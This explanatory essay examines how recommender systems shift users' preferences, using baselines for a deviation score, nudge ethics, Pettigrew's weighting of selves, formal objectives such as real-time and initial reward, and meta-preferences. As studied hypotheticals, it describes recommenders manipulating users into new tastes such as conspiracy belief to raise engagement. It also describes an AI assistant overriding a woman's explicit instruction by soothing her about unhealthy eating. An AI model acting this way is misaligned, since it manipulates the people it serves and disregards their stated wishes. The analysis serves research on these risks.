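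The penalty reduced engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but few companies would readily accept it. For the myopic system, the penalty instead raised engagement from 5.71 to 6.20. A myopic system maximises each step separately, so its total engagement can rise or fall, and Carroll and colleagues call its behaviour under the penalty somewhat arbitrary.

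The rise from 6.33 to 16.05 shows that the training worked, but not that users were better off, because the sum, with equal weights, is what the penalised system was trained to raise. The simulation has no separate measure of whether users were better off. The main independent evidence is a set of plots in which the penalised system leaves users closer to their initial and random-feed preferences, a result the researchers judged by eye to be more desirable.

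A company would have to rely on the learned network instead of the true preferences. The network still ranked the penalised long-horizon systems well above the unpenalised ones. But for the unpenalised system in the table, which had caused the most deviation, it underestimated D against the random feed by more than half, at 3.53 instead of 8.58. The estimates may therefore be good enough for comparing two recommenders, but a company that set a fixed limit on D could approve a system whose true D was well above it.

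The test conditions were also favorable, because in half of the network's training records the simulated recommender had shown an even mix of content 80% of the time. Much of the training data was therefore close to the random baseline. A real platform that has always ranked by predicted engagement would have little such data.

### Evidence from real users

A search for later tests of D on real users found none. Researchers could test only the model's predictions of behaviour, but that would still be worth doing. A platform could give a small random group of new users a random feed, wait several months, and compare what they choose with what the network predicted.

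*MEMOIR* (2026), a recommender designed to keep up with changing tastes, uses real records to compare each user with their own recent past. One of its measures calculates how much the mix of categories a person engages with differs from one period to the next. Another is the share of items in a period that the person had never encountered before. *MEMOIR* finds that change is the dominant pattern among its users. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) traces changing preferences through a million real engagement events and finds sudden bursts of interest particularly ambiguous, since a burst can reflect a short-term need, curiosity about an event, or the start of a lasting interest.

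Both help a system avoid recommending things people no longer want. Neither isolates the part of a change that the recommender caused.

### What each baseline counts as a shift

The score depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose Ana's preferences for pop and jazz in June are (0.5, 0.8), and she picks a jazz clip with features (0.2, 0.9). The clip is worth 0.82 to her. The table shows what the clip adds to D under four baselines, each with invented preferences.

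| Baseline | Ana's preferences under it (pop, jazz) | Value of the clip | Added to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her preferences in January | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| A random feed | (0.7, 0.4) | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| No app | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| A chronological feed | (0.5, 0.7) | 0.73 | 0.09 |

Without the app, Ana would have spent more evenings listening to her flatmate. With a chronological feed, she would have seen everything her flatmate's band posted. The app looks six times as influential under the January baseline as under the chronological one, even though her actual tastes are the same in every row.

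Using the January baseline doesn't require guessing what would have happened otherwise, but it attributes all of Ana's change to the app, including the part due to her flatmate. Carroll and colleagues themselves call it very crude. The same problem arises in research on stopping artificial agents from causing side effects, where a starting-state baseline "counts all natural dynamics as side effects", in the words of *SafeLife 1.0*. An agent penalised in this way may start preventing changes that would have happened without it, which *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) calls interference. A recommender that interfered with Ana would keep recommending pop to her. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues warn that optimising for initial preferences risks lock-in, where the system holds a person to what they used to want. Some researchers have nevertheless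 made stability a goal, and that paper cites *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) as an example.

Carroll and colleagues (2022) use the preference shifts that occur under a random feed as their baseline, and call them *natural preference shifts*. Ideally, the baseline would come from a user who knows about all available content, can process it, and has full control over how their preferences develop. No such user exists, so they substitute random slates, which at least remove the recommender's control over what comes next. This is still far from the ideal, because someone scrolling through random uploads is not well informed and has less control over what they see than someone with a search box. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) calls the reasoning promising but the execution lacking, mainly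 because the approach leaves out whether users welcome the shift.

A random feed also depends on the content available. If creators have learned that outrage gets promoted, and 40% of uploads are now outrage clips, then about 40% of a random feed will be outrage clips. The simulation avoided this problem by spreading content evenly over the circle. But users shown its random feed still drifted towards 80°, where the experimenters had placed an attractor, so the "natural" shift resulted from a setting they had chosen.

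A baseline with no system seems closest to what people mean when they ask what an app has done to them, but it is unclear what would replace the app. Ana might have read books, watched television or used a rival app with a worse feed. The baseline could also remove the app for Ana alone or for everyone, and her friends' tastes would differ between the two cases. Carroll and colleagues (2024) rely on a "do nothing" policy in several definitions and concede that such a policy is hard to specify in practice. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) adds that doing nothing is not always safe.

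*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a baseline of this type to remove a recommender's incentive to change people. The designers choose a default action, and training scores each recommendation as if the user's preferences had developed as they would have under that default. The system therefore gets no reward for changing the user. But preferences may still drift as a side effect, so the method is safe only if unintended drift is usually harmless. Beyond a single time step, experiments also cannot identify the effects that the method needs to estimate.

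A baseline that describes a world without the system creates another problem once the system has acted. By June Carla runs three times a week, while in the baseline world she is still watching sitcoms. A system rewarded for closeness to that world has a reason to move her back, as in the calculation above. The side-effects literature calls this offsetting, and *Low impact agency* (2023) objects that it ignores the harm a reversal may do. The usual repair is to restart the comparison at every step from the person's latest state. This removes the reason to undo Carla's running, but it would also let a system change people gradually, because each month's comparison would start from preferences the system had already shifted.

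When Twitter introduced algorithmic ranking in 2016, it kept 1% of its users on a chronological feed, so researchers could observe a comparison group instead of simulating one. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) discuss this case in *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?*, which considers how a judge could decide whether an algorithm had amplified a post. They focus on how many people see content rather than how it changes people's tastes, but both questions need a baseline. They point out that chronological order rewards accounts that post often and has no defence against spam. On Facebook, someone would have to decide whether to include posts from groups, or posts on which friends have commented. On Spotify or YouTube, a chronological list of every new item would be essentially useless.

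A chronological feed also reflects the algorithm it replaces, because it includes posts from accounts the algorithm led the user to follow, as in the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. Comparing the user's two feeds would therefore understate the algorithm's effect.

### Whether any baseline is natural or good

A natural baseline may not exist. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) argue in *Making Amplification Measurable* that no baseline is neutral or correct for all purposes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm*, by contrast, describes algorithmic amplification as extra reach relative to "some other neutral baseline". Stray et al. recommend comparing several algorithms, perhaps including the platform's own previous version, and stating the period that the comparison covers. The period matters because in some experiments users took three to six months to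 adapt to a new algorithm. Creators adapt as well, so the baseline shifts along with the system it is used to measure.

Using several baselines would also make D more informative. Ana's scores of 0.55 against January and 0.09 against a chronological feed of accounts she follows suggest that most of her change would have happened on that feed too. If all four scores had been high, the app's ranking would be a much more likely cause. Publishing every score would also make it harder for a company to pick the baseline that makes it look best.

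Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe that the baseline, the way people's preferences develop without a system, "is not guaranteed to be 'perfect'", and that a designer who adopts it as the standard gives up on helping people do better. They also tried it as a strict limit, allowing a system to maximise reward only if preferences developed exactly as they would have without it. A music service held to that limit could never introduce Ana to jazz. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy under the limit was to do nothing.

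In the 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues claim much less for their safe shifts. They sum up their approach as "we don't know what good shifts are", and they expect that staying near a few trusted shifts will keep things from going too badly. A large deviation is a reason to investigate a recommender. They accept that the method will penalise some harmless systems because their list of safe shifts is incomplete. Carla's case would be one such false alarm, which an investigator could clear up by asking her.

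A screen can also miss harm, and the caution gives less protection against that. Suppose hostile posts about Dev's out-group are so common on the platform that a random feed would have made him almost as contemptuous as the ranked one did. His baseline self would then value those posts nearly as highly as he does, so D would be close to zero and nobody would have a reason to look at his case.

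## Choosing which of a person's preferences do the judging

Suppose an assessor asks Dev whether the feed changed him for the better. In June he says yes, but in January he would have said no. The feed has changed the preferences he judges by, so his answer depends on when he is asked.

Any rule that uses only a person's earlier and later answers must treat Ana and Dev alike, because both would have said no beforehand and yes afterwards. If the assessor always trusts the earlier answer, Ana's change may count as undesirable, since she found jazz dull in January and might well have turned down a feed that was going to fill her evenings with it. Always trusting the later answer would mean counting Dev's contempt as an improvement.

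### When an experience changes the judge

The philosopher L. A. Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can be transformative, and Friedman (2015) quotes her definitions in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something they could not have learned any other way. It is personally transformative if it substantially changes their point of view, for instance by revising their core preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as an example of both.

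Paul (2014), in *Transformative Experience*, imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. All your friends and relatives have done it, and they tell you it is the best thing ever. Their enthusiasm is weak evidence that the change is good, because becoming vampires may have caused it. A company that surveys its long-standing users about their feeds has the same problem.

Most changes that a recommender causes are smaller than this. A taste for jazz is hardly a core preference, and Ana could have heard a few clips before committing to anything. But the recommender cases are harder in another way, because someone who might become a vampire at least knows that they have a decision to make, whereas Dev never faced one.

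People can also approve of a change beforehand and regret it afterwards. Carroll and colleagues (2024) adapt an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he will hate the life. An assistant that follows his present preferences will therefore lead him into that life, while one that follows his later preferences won't help him pursue his greatest ambition. Telling him he has overlooked his own happiness doesn't resolve the conflict, because he has already said he would accept being unhappy.

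### "As judged by themselves"

Governments face a version of this problem when they use nudges. A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that makes people more likely to choose one option without removing the others, such as listing the healthy dishes first on a cafeteria menu. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". A feed's ranking works much like the menu, but it puts most options so far down that nobody will see them.

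Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, reads the standard hypothetically, so that a nudge is legitimate if the person would be glad of it afterwards, given time to reflect, all the relevant evidence and no irrational habits of thought. This idealisation helps if Dev's contempt depends on false claims about the out-group, because an idealised Dev would lose the contempt and object to the feed. But if his contempt would survive full information, he would still be glad of the feed.

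The idealisation also requires someone to decide which habits of thought are irrational. Pettigrew's example is a person who pays £140 a month into a pension and could pay £200, but who cares very little about their old age. Some theorists would remove that attitude as a defect and others would keep it, so the result of the idealisation depends on which of them is right. Pettigrew thinks the assessor should nearly always use the nudged person's own view of rationality.

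Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, says his standard gives a clear answer when people already know what they want and the nudge helps them get it, as when an app makes its settings easier to find. It is also clear when people have a self-control problem, as Ben does, and the nudge helps them overcome it. The standard is ambiguous when people would be content with the results of several different nudges, or when the nudge itself produces the preferences they have afterwards. If an app had pushed folk music on Ana, she might have become an equally contented folk fan, and that outcome would have met the standard too.

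Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* quotes a reply in which the economist Robert Sugden criticised this part of Sunstein's account. A patient called Thomas is deciding whether to have an operation, and he will be happy with his decision whichever way a nudge sends him. If we judge by his later preferences, any nudge that changes his decision makes him better off. Sugden thinks Sunstein is wrong to suppose that the nudge changes Thomas's preferences at all. That may be right about one conversation with a doctor, but it is harder to believe about a feed that someone sees every day for years. In the experiments on X, even a few weeks of a different feed could shift what people thought.

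In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) accept that the standard is indeterminate for transformative experiences, because people might be happy with their choices either way. They suggest that comparing people's welfare might settle such cases, but acknowledge serious doubts about whether two such different lives can be measured on the same scale.

### Weighting a person's different selves

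An obvious fix is to ask the person both before and after the change, and to approve it only if they say yes both times. That would rule out Dev's feed, and also Ana's if she would have refused it in January. Pettigrew describes a case that passes this test and still looks like a mistake, alongside a simpler case. In both, a person without children is deciding whether to adopt. His numbers measure how much the person values each life at each moment.

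| Case | When the person judges | Value of a child-free life | Value of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | Before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent | After adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent | Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent | After adopting | 8 | 12 |

Before adopting, the unhappy parent values parenthood more than being child-free (128 against 120), and they still do afterwards (12 against 8), so a nudge towards adoption passes whether it is judged by the earlier preferences or the later ones. But adopting takes this person from a life they value highly to one they hardly value. Pettigrew thinks they would do better to stay child-free and put up with a slight regret.

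Pettigrew's solution comes from his book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person as a group of selves at different times. The present self decides for the whole group, and should use a weighted average of what its members want. Suppose the present self gives itself three quarters of the weight and the future self a quarter. For the unhappy parent, adopting is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. Staying child-free is worth more, at 120, because in that life the person's values never change, so the nudge fails. Pettigrew keeps the requirement to ask before and after, but both answers must now use weighted averages.

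In the case of the happy parent, the same weights make adopting worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, against 12 for staying child-free. A government could therefore legitimately nudge this person into adopting, even though they now prefer not to. This conflicts with Pettigrew's earlier view that such a nudge does not seem legitimate. Adopting comes out ahead as long as the future self gets more than a thirtieth of the total weight. Very strong future preferences can thus outweigh mild present ones, which is worrying when the influence itself makes the future preferences strong, as a feed that turns users into fanatics might.

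As a partial safeguard, Pettigrew says people owe some weight to each of their selves, except those whose values they find morally abhorrent. If the test were applied in January, Dev could therefore give his June self no weight, and the feed would fail. But the safeguard protects whatever morality a person starts with, so a bigot who finds tolerance abhorrent could use it to reject a feed that would make him kinder.

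Beyond these obligations, people have considerable freedom to set their own weights. Many give less weight to a future self they don't recognise as themselves. An outsider can look for clues in what people say and their past choices, but the weights are harder to discover than ordinary preferences, and many people have never set any. When someone hasn't, Pettigrew would allow a nudge only with strong evidence that the person would set weights that favour it. A government that nudged people without such evidence would be shaping its citizens' ends for them. He extends the worry to other actors with great power over people's lives, and a company whose app takes up several hours of someone's day might be one of them.

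### A formal version of the problem

Carroll and colleagues model the problem mathematically by modifying the Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated decisions. The standard model has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions the system can take, and a rule giving the probability of each next state. A single reward function scores every step. A policy is a plan for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

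Their version, the *dynamic-reward* Markov decision process, adds a set Θ of states that the person can be in. Each state θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can move the person from one θ to another. These states cover everything that affects how someone evaluates a step, including beliefs and emotions, so a change in θ need not be a change in preference. The score of a policy π according to θ is

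EU_θ(π) = E[Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

where sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the action, and E is again an average. A reward function can score steps that happen while the person is in some other state, so January's Dev can score what the app shows him in June. A problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every θ that the person could reach.

In the paper's main example, the system chooses at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Showing him some makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, while doing nothing returns him to his original state. The numbers for doing nothing come from an example in the paper's appendix with the same mathematical structure.

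| Action | Score from the original Bob | Score from Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob would always want the system to do nothing, even while he was a conspiracy theorist, whereas the converted Bob would always want it to recommend conspiracy theories. No policy is best for both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

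Suppose the system tries to maximise the total of Bob's scores, using the score he would give at each moment. Over H steps, doing nothing gives a total of 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout gives −100 at the first step, while he still objects, and 100 at each later step, for a total of 100H − 200. Doing nothing gives the higher total over two steps (20 against 0), but showing him conspiracy theories gives the higher total over three steps (100 against 30) and over ten (800 against 100).

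Pettigrew's weights help explain why the answer switches after two steps. If each of Bob's selves scored the whole sequence, influence would be the better policy once the converted selves together held more than 55% of the weight. With equal weights, they hold half over two steps and two thirds over three. In this example, adding up scores moment by moment gives the same totals as weighting all the selves equally, so influence becomes the better policy simply because the conversion lasts long enough. If the original Bob held three quarters of the weight, influence would be the worse policy however long the conversion lasted.

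The example seems easy largely because the theories are presumably false. Carroll and colleagues mention that designers could score each step as the person would if they had correct beliefs, and the converted Bob might then agree with his original self. This approach would not help with preferences that don't depend on a mistake.

Even if designers treat the person's preferences as part of the state of the world, they still have to decide which of the person's reward functions scores a step during which those preferences change. Carroll and colleagues prove that once designers have chosen a rule for this, they can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process. Because this works for any rule, they have to choose the rule on other grounds.

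### Eight objectives

They compare eight such rules, which they call objectives.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Reason for choosing it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The sum of scores, each from the person as they are at that step | The person living through a moment should judge it | It can pay to change people into selves who give higher scores |
| Final reward | The sum of scores, all from the person as they are at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Only the last self counts, and the system can shape that self |
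| Initial reward | The sum of scores, all from the person as they were at the start | Later changes in the scorer can't raise the score | It causes lock-in, and can make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The sum of scores from the person as they would have been at each step if the system had done nothing | It lets people change as they would have anyway | It gives up on helping people change for the better, and can still lead to bad influence |
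| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave preferences to develop as they would without the system | It rules out influence | It often leaves the system nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The score of the next action alone, from the person as they are now | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change anyone | Some influence pays off at once, as clickbait does |
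| Privileged reward | The sum of scores, all from one set of preferences that designers consider correct | Some states of mind make better judges than others | Designers have to pick the judge, and may still push the person away from those preferences |
| ParetoUD | No sum: the system looks for a policy that every self rates at least as high as inaction, and that can't be improved for one self without costing another | No self should lose | Inaction is often the only policy that qualifies |

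Long-horizon recommenders that train on engagement come close to optimizing real-time reward. Someone could defend this objective by arguing that if the converted Bob really does gain 100 at every step, perhaps the system should convert him. Carroll and colleagues reply that this requires one self's 100 to be on the same scale as another self's −100, which philosophers and economists dispute. The original Bob might also exaggerate his objection to match the length of the sequence, but the converted Bob could then exaggerate in return, and the numbers would never settle.

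Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which maximizing real-time reward goes against what every self prefers. A person's original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and their changed self scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both prefer inaction. But the changed self scores every action 20 points higher, so the system gains by creating that self and maintaining it. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Carroll and colleagues would rather respect a judgement on which all the selves agree, though one could argue that the system should make the person into someone who enjoys everything more.

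Final reward constrains a system even less than real-time reward does. With real-time reward, the system had to accept a score of −100 from the original Bob before it could gain from changing him. With final reward, the original Bob's score is never counted. A single step is enough, since showing Bob one batch of conspiracy theories creates a final Bob who scores that step at 100, while doing nothing leaves one who scores the step at 10. People's later judgments are a poor guide when the system can choose what they come to believe, though they are a good guide when people have learned something along the way, which is why the objective looked attractive. Sunstein's standard has the same weakness when it relies on a person's later preferences.

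Initial reward works well if Bob starts out unconverted, because the system then leaves him alone. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep showing him the theories. If he somehow stopped believing them, the system would ignore his new preference and convert him again. Holding a person to his initial preferences in this way is called lock-in. Carroll and colleagues give the more realistic case of a therapy chatbot that learns what a user wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging them after he would otherwise have begun to question them. Updating the system's estimate of his preferences from time to time may not help, because a person whose preferences it has kept from changing will report the same ones again.

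A system can also lock people in by keeping new experiences away from them. In an imagined version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, a player comes to enjoy whichever task they do. At first they care only about the score and about delivering plates. Then they notice that they could raise the score by carrying an onion to the pot on their way back. Doing so would make them start to enjoy handling onions and deliver fewer plates, so a robot that optimises for their initial preferences would try to stop them from using even one onion. Similarly, an app that served only Ana's January tastes would do best to keep her from ever hearing a jazz clip she might like.

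A system that serves someone's initial preferences can still change those preferences drastically. The man who wants to be a poet initially scores the poet's life highly, so a system using initial reward would push him into it and keep him there, even though he would by then score every step at −10. Natural shifts reward gives the same result, because he would have kept his ambition if the system had left him alone. Real-time reward handles this case well, since the unhappy poet's low scores count against the policy. But real-time reward also leads the system to convert Bob, which initial reward would have prevented.

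### Requiring every self to agree

Carroll and colleagues designed the last objective in the table to avoid choosing between selves. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

or, in words, if every state the person could reach rates the policy at least as high as having the system do nothing. Several policies may pass, so the objective selects one that can't be improved for any self without making another worse off (the P in ParetoUD stands for Pareto, whose name economists give to this condition).

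The rule can allow a good deal of influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the system can persuade Taylor to do either. Each future Taylor would prefer their own career, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided would be worst. The rule therefore allows the system to push Taylor in either direction.

Such agreement is rare, and a single objection rules out a policy. The converted Bob would give a score of 100 to each step that shows him conspiracy theories, but the original Bob prefers inaction, so the system may not show him any. Inaction is also the only policy that qualifies in the poet's case. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no action passes, designers should consider whether to build the system at all.

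The word "reachable" makes the rule stricter still. It covers every state that some policy could produce, including those nobody intends. Suppose Ana's app could turn her into a purist who can't bear jazz. Even though the app will never do this, a jazz feed fails the rule because that possible Ana would rate it below no feed. The more ways a system can change people, the more possible selves its actions must satisfy.

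A policy with a harmful part can still pass, because each self rates the policy as a whole. Suppose Dev has only two reachable states, his January self and his June self. Both value a year of the app's comedy clips at 10 and having no app at 0. The January self values the hostile posts at −4, and the June self values them at +4.

| Feed | Rated by January's Dev | Rated by June's Dev |
|---|---|---|
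| No app | 0 | 0 |
| Comedy only | 10 | 10 |
| Comedy and hostile posts | 6 | 14 |

January's Dev and June's Dev both rank either feed above having no app. Removing the hostile posts would be better for January's Dev but worse for June's, so neither feed counts as an improvement on the other under the rule, which gives no reason to prefer comedy alone. An assessor could avoid this problem by testing the hostile posts separately against the comedy feed, in which case January's Dev would veto them.

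The rule also doesn't consider how the system influences the person. In another of the paper's examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one less than he aims for, so the system can get him to two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. That policy satisfies ParetoUD, and Carroll and colleagues say they find the policy hard to assess.

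### Regret as evidence

No company could collect scores from every possible self. Regret is easier to observe, since people undo choices they regret, complain about them or admit their regret in surveys. Konigsberg (2014), in *Avoiding Undesired Choices Using Intelligent Adaptive Systems*, proposed regret as one sign that a recommender had shifted someone's preferences undesirably.

Konigsberg, a researcher at General Motors, studied preference reversals within a single choice. In one example, a driver looking for somewhere to go values a restaurant at 10 and a club with live music at 5. The car's recommender then adds a music festival to the list. The driver values the festival at only 7, but thinking about it makes live music more appealing and raises the club's value by 15, so the driver now prefers the club. This might be a bias, or the festival might have reminded the driver of something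 they really would enjoy. Konigsberg admits that there is no single clear-cut way to tell, and offers rules of thumb. A shift is suspect if it goes against what the person usually chooses, if people tend to regret or retract choices of that kind, or if it involves an item that has often led other people into such choices. A system could learn which lists produce regret and then warn the user or change the list.

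For changes that take months, the regret test gives the right answer about Ben, who wishes in the morning that he had not watched the clips. Comparing a choice with the person's usual choices works less well. This test would count against Ana's first evenings of jazz, and by June it would no longer count against Ben, because by then he usually chooses outrage clips.

The regret test fails for Dev, who regrets nothing. An influence that changes someone's preferences thoroughly enough leaves no regret, so the test detects only incomplete manipulation. If, over the next year, Ben's feed also eroded his wish to treat strangers fairly, his regret would fade, and a company tracking regret would record the change as an improvement.

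A company that trained its system to reduce regret would make this worse. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman with health problems who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Its designers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. The assistant therefore ignores her original request and supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied. Her earlier self would have been horrified, but she feels no regret that anyone could measure.

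Regret can also follow a good decision. Pettigrew's unhappy parent would slightly regret staying child-free, but would still be far better off than if they had adopted. An assessor can reasonably treat widespread regret as grounds for suspicion, but a lack of regret is reassuring only if there is independent reason to think the influence did not change people's standards.

### One structure, two stories

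Carroll and colleagues argue in an appendix that none of these objectives will be right in every case. They describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energises her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she will be tired and won't want the nudge.

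These numbers are the same as Bob's, and the actions have the same effects. Only the story differs, since Bob is drawn into conspiracy theories and Diana gains the energy to get off the couch. Many people would say that the original Bob is the better judge in his case, but that the energised Diana is the better judge in hers, even though she exists only because of the system's influence. The table shows what each objective recommends if Bob starts out unconverted, Diana starts out tired, and the sequence lasts at least three steps.

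| Objective | Bob and the conspiracy theories | Diana and the workout | The reluctant poet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Influence | Influence | Do nothing |
| Final reward | Influence | Influence | Influence until the last step |
| Initial reward | Do nothing | Do nothing | Influence |
| Natural shifts reward | Do nothing | Do nothing | Influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |
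| Myopic reward | Do nothing | Do nothing | Influence |
| Privileged reward | Depends on the chosen judge | Depends on the chosen judge | Depends on the chosen judge |
| ParetoUD | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |

The columns for Bob and Diana are the same in every row because each rule receives the same numbers in both cases. Such a rule can't protect Bob and also get Diana moving, just as D could not separate Ben from Carla. Designers could choose a separate judge for each case by hand, but that is hard for a video app, which recommends running clips, political clips and much else to the same person. Its designers need a rule that works for all of them.

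The argument works only if the right answer differs between the two cases, which Carroll and colleagues assume for the sake of argument. They say that nudging Diana against her wishes might be paternalistic, and they rate doing nothing as roughly acceptable and the nudge as hard to judge. Someone who thinks the trainer should leave Diana alone can use initial reward in both cases without contradiction. That person would still need an answer for cases like Ana's, where her earlier preferences seem a poor reason to keep jazz from her.

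A more technical objection is that the model is incomplete. If Bob and Diana differ in a way that matters, a complete description of their preferences should include the difference, and their numbers would no longer match. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on an incomplete description, but reply that real descriptions will be incomplete too. Designers can't learn from people everything that bears on such a judgement, and may well end up with very similar numbers for cases that deserve opposite treatment.

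So the argument rules out only those formal criteria that use nothing more than how much each self likes each action and how actions change the self. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score the change from one set of preferences to another, as well as the actions. Diana might say, while still on the couch, that she would like to become someone who enjoys a workout, and Bob might say that he would hate to become a conspiracy theorist. Their scores would then differ before the system had influenced either of them.

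## Asking what the user wants to want

Diana's wish to enjoy a workout and Bob's horror of becoming a conspiracy theorist are meta-preferences, meaning preferences about their own preferences. The idea comes from work on free will, and philosophers have looked for problems with it for fifty years.

### Frankfurt's addicts

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished two levels of desire. As Pomona College's lecture notes on his paper define them, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch another clip, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. Frankfurt uses "a person's will" to mean the first-order desire that actually moves them to act. A second-order *volition* is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be one's will.

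Someone can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving for the drug in order to understand it, but doesn't want to act on it.

Frankfurt then compares three addicts who all take the drug. The unwilling addict wants to be rid of his craving but gives in to it, moved by what Frankfurt calls "a force other than his own". The wanton addict never considers whether he wants to want the drug. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction, and Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely, even though he would have craved it whether or not he wanted to.

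Ben resembles the unwilling addict, and Dev in June resembles the willing one. Most people are probably wantons about much of what they watch, since few have any view on whether they should like, say, cooking videos.

### Welcome and unwelcome shifts

Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin apply this distinction to recommenders in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. Because some users like the shift a recommender causes, they claim that the only way to tell welcome shifts from unwelcome ones is to learn users' meta-preferences. Ashton and Franklin name four combinations.

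| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| Likes having that attitude | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| Dislikes having that attitude | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

The next table places the four users in these cells. For Dev, the preference in question is his liking for hostile posts about the out-group.

| User and content | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, jazz | Dislikes it, with no view on whether she should | Righteous pleasure |
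| Ben, outrage clips | Righteous hatred | Guilty pleasure |
| Carla, running | Guilty hatred | Righteous pleasure |
| Dev, hostile posts | Righteous hatred | Righteous pleasure |

By June, only Ben objects to his own taste. The January answers separate the cases better, because Carla wanted her change, Ben and Dev would have opposed theirs, and Ana had no opinion. But relying on them favours the earlier self again, so a bigot who is content with his views could still reject a feed that would make him kinder.

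Ashton and Franklin point out that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. Changing that wish might take something like a chronic illness. This stability makes meta-preferences a more convenient standard, but a bigot's meta-preferences may be stable too.

Their use of "only" also needs care, because the claim is close to true by definition if "welcome" means welcome to the user. But a change the user welcomes isn't necessarily desirable. An assessor may object to the change in Dev on other grounds, such as how it affects the people he despises.

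### Wanting to change, and caring how

Wishing one didn't like something is slightly different from wanting to stop liking it. Ashton and Franklin call preferences about one's future preferences *conative preferences*. One of the researchers, for example, dislikes mushrooms and wants to like them more, so as not to miss out on a whole cuisine. A guilty pleasure need not involve such a wish, since a person may be embarrassed by their love of 1970s musicals and have no intention of giving it up. An assessor should therefore ask Ben whether he is merely embarrassed by the clips or wants to stop enjoying them.

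A recommender can fail people by changing them against their conative preferences or by keeping them from a change they want. Carroll and colleagues' score D can miss the second fault. An app that showed Carla only sitcoms, and so left her preferences as they were, would score zero against her January baseline while denying her a change she had wanted for years.

People also have preferences about how their preferences form. Franklin and colleagues call these *preference-change preferences* and argue that a change can satisfy someone's meta-preferences and still be wrong because of how it came about. Carla might welcome training videos that gave her a taste for running, but object if the app had given her the same taste by filling her feed with clips that made her ashamed of her body.

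### Asking permission first

Ashton and Franklin suggest that if a recommender could predict how an item would change someone, it could ask that person before showing it. They compare this with film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content. They note that a classification doesn't describe how the film will affect the viewer, as a recommender would have to.

That is much harder. Even with simulated users, Carroll and colleagues' network underestimated one recommender's deviation by more than half. A single jazz clip will hardly change anyone, and few people would want to answer a question before every clip. An app could instead ask about a longer series of recommendations. It could tell Ana that people who start watching these clips often end up watching them most evenings, then ask whether she wants them in her feed.

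Ana's answer in January would still be poorly informed, because she didn't yet know what it was like to love jazz. She could agree to a month's trial and answer again at the end. Her second answer would be better informed but less independent of the app, because a month of jazz might have influenced it.

### What behaviour reveals

Étienne Brown's *Recommended Selves* builds on Frankfurt's distinction. Brown describes two parts of living authentically, self-understanding and *volitional alignment*, which means acting on desires one endorses. He argues that recommenders undermine this alignment by design, because the behaviour they learn from is a poor guide to second-order desires.

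Someone who pauses on a video for twelve seconds may like it, be hate-watching it, or have looked up because their spouse was talking. Brown adds that such a pause is barely a decision. He draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that inferring preferences requires sources of information besides behavior, including introspection and discussion.

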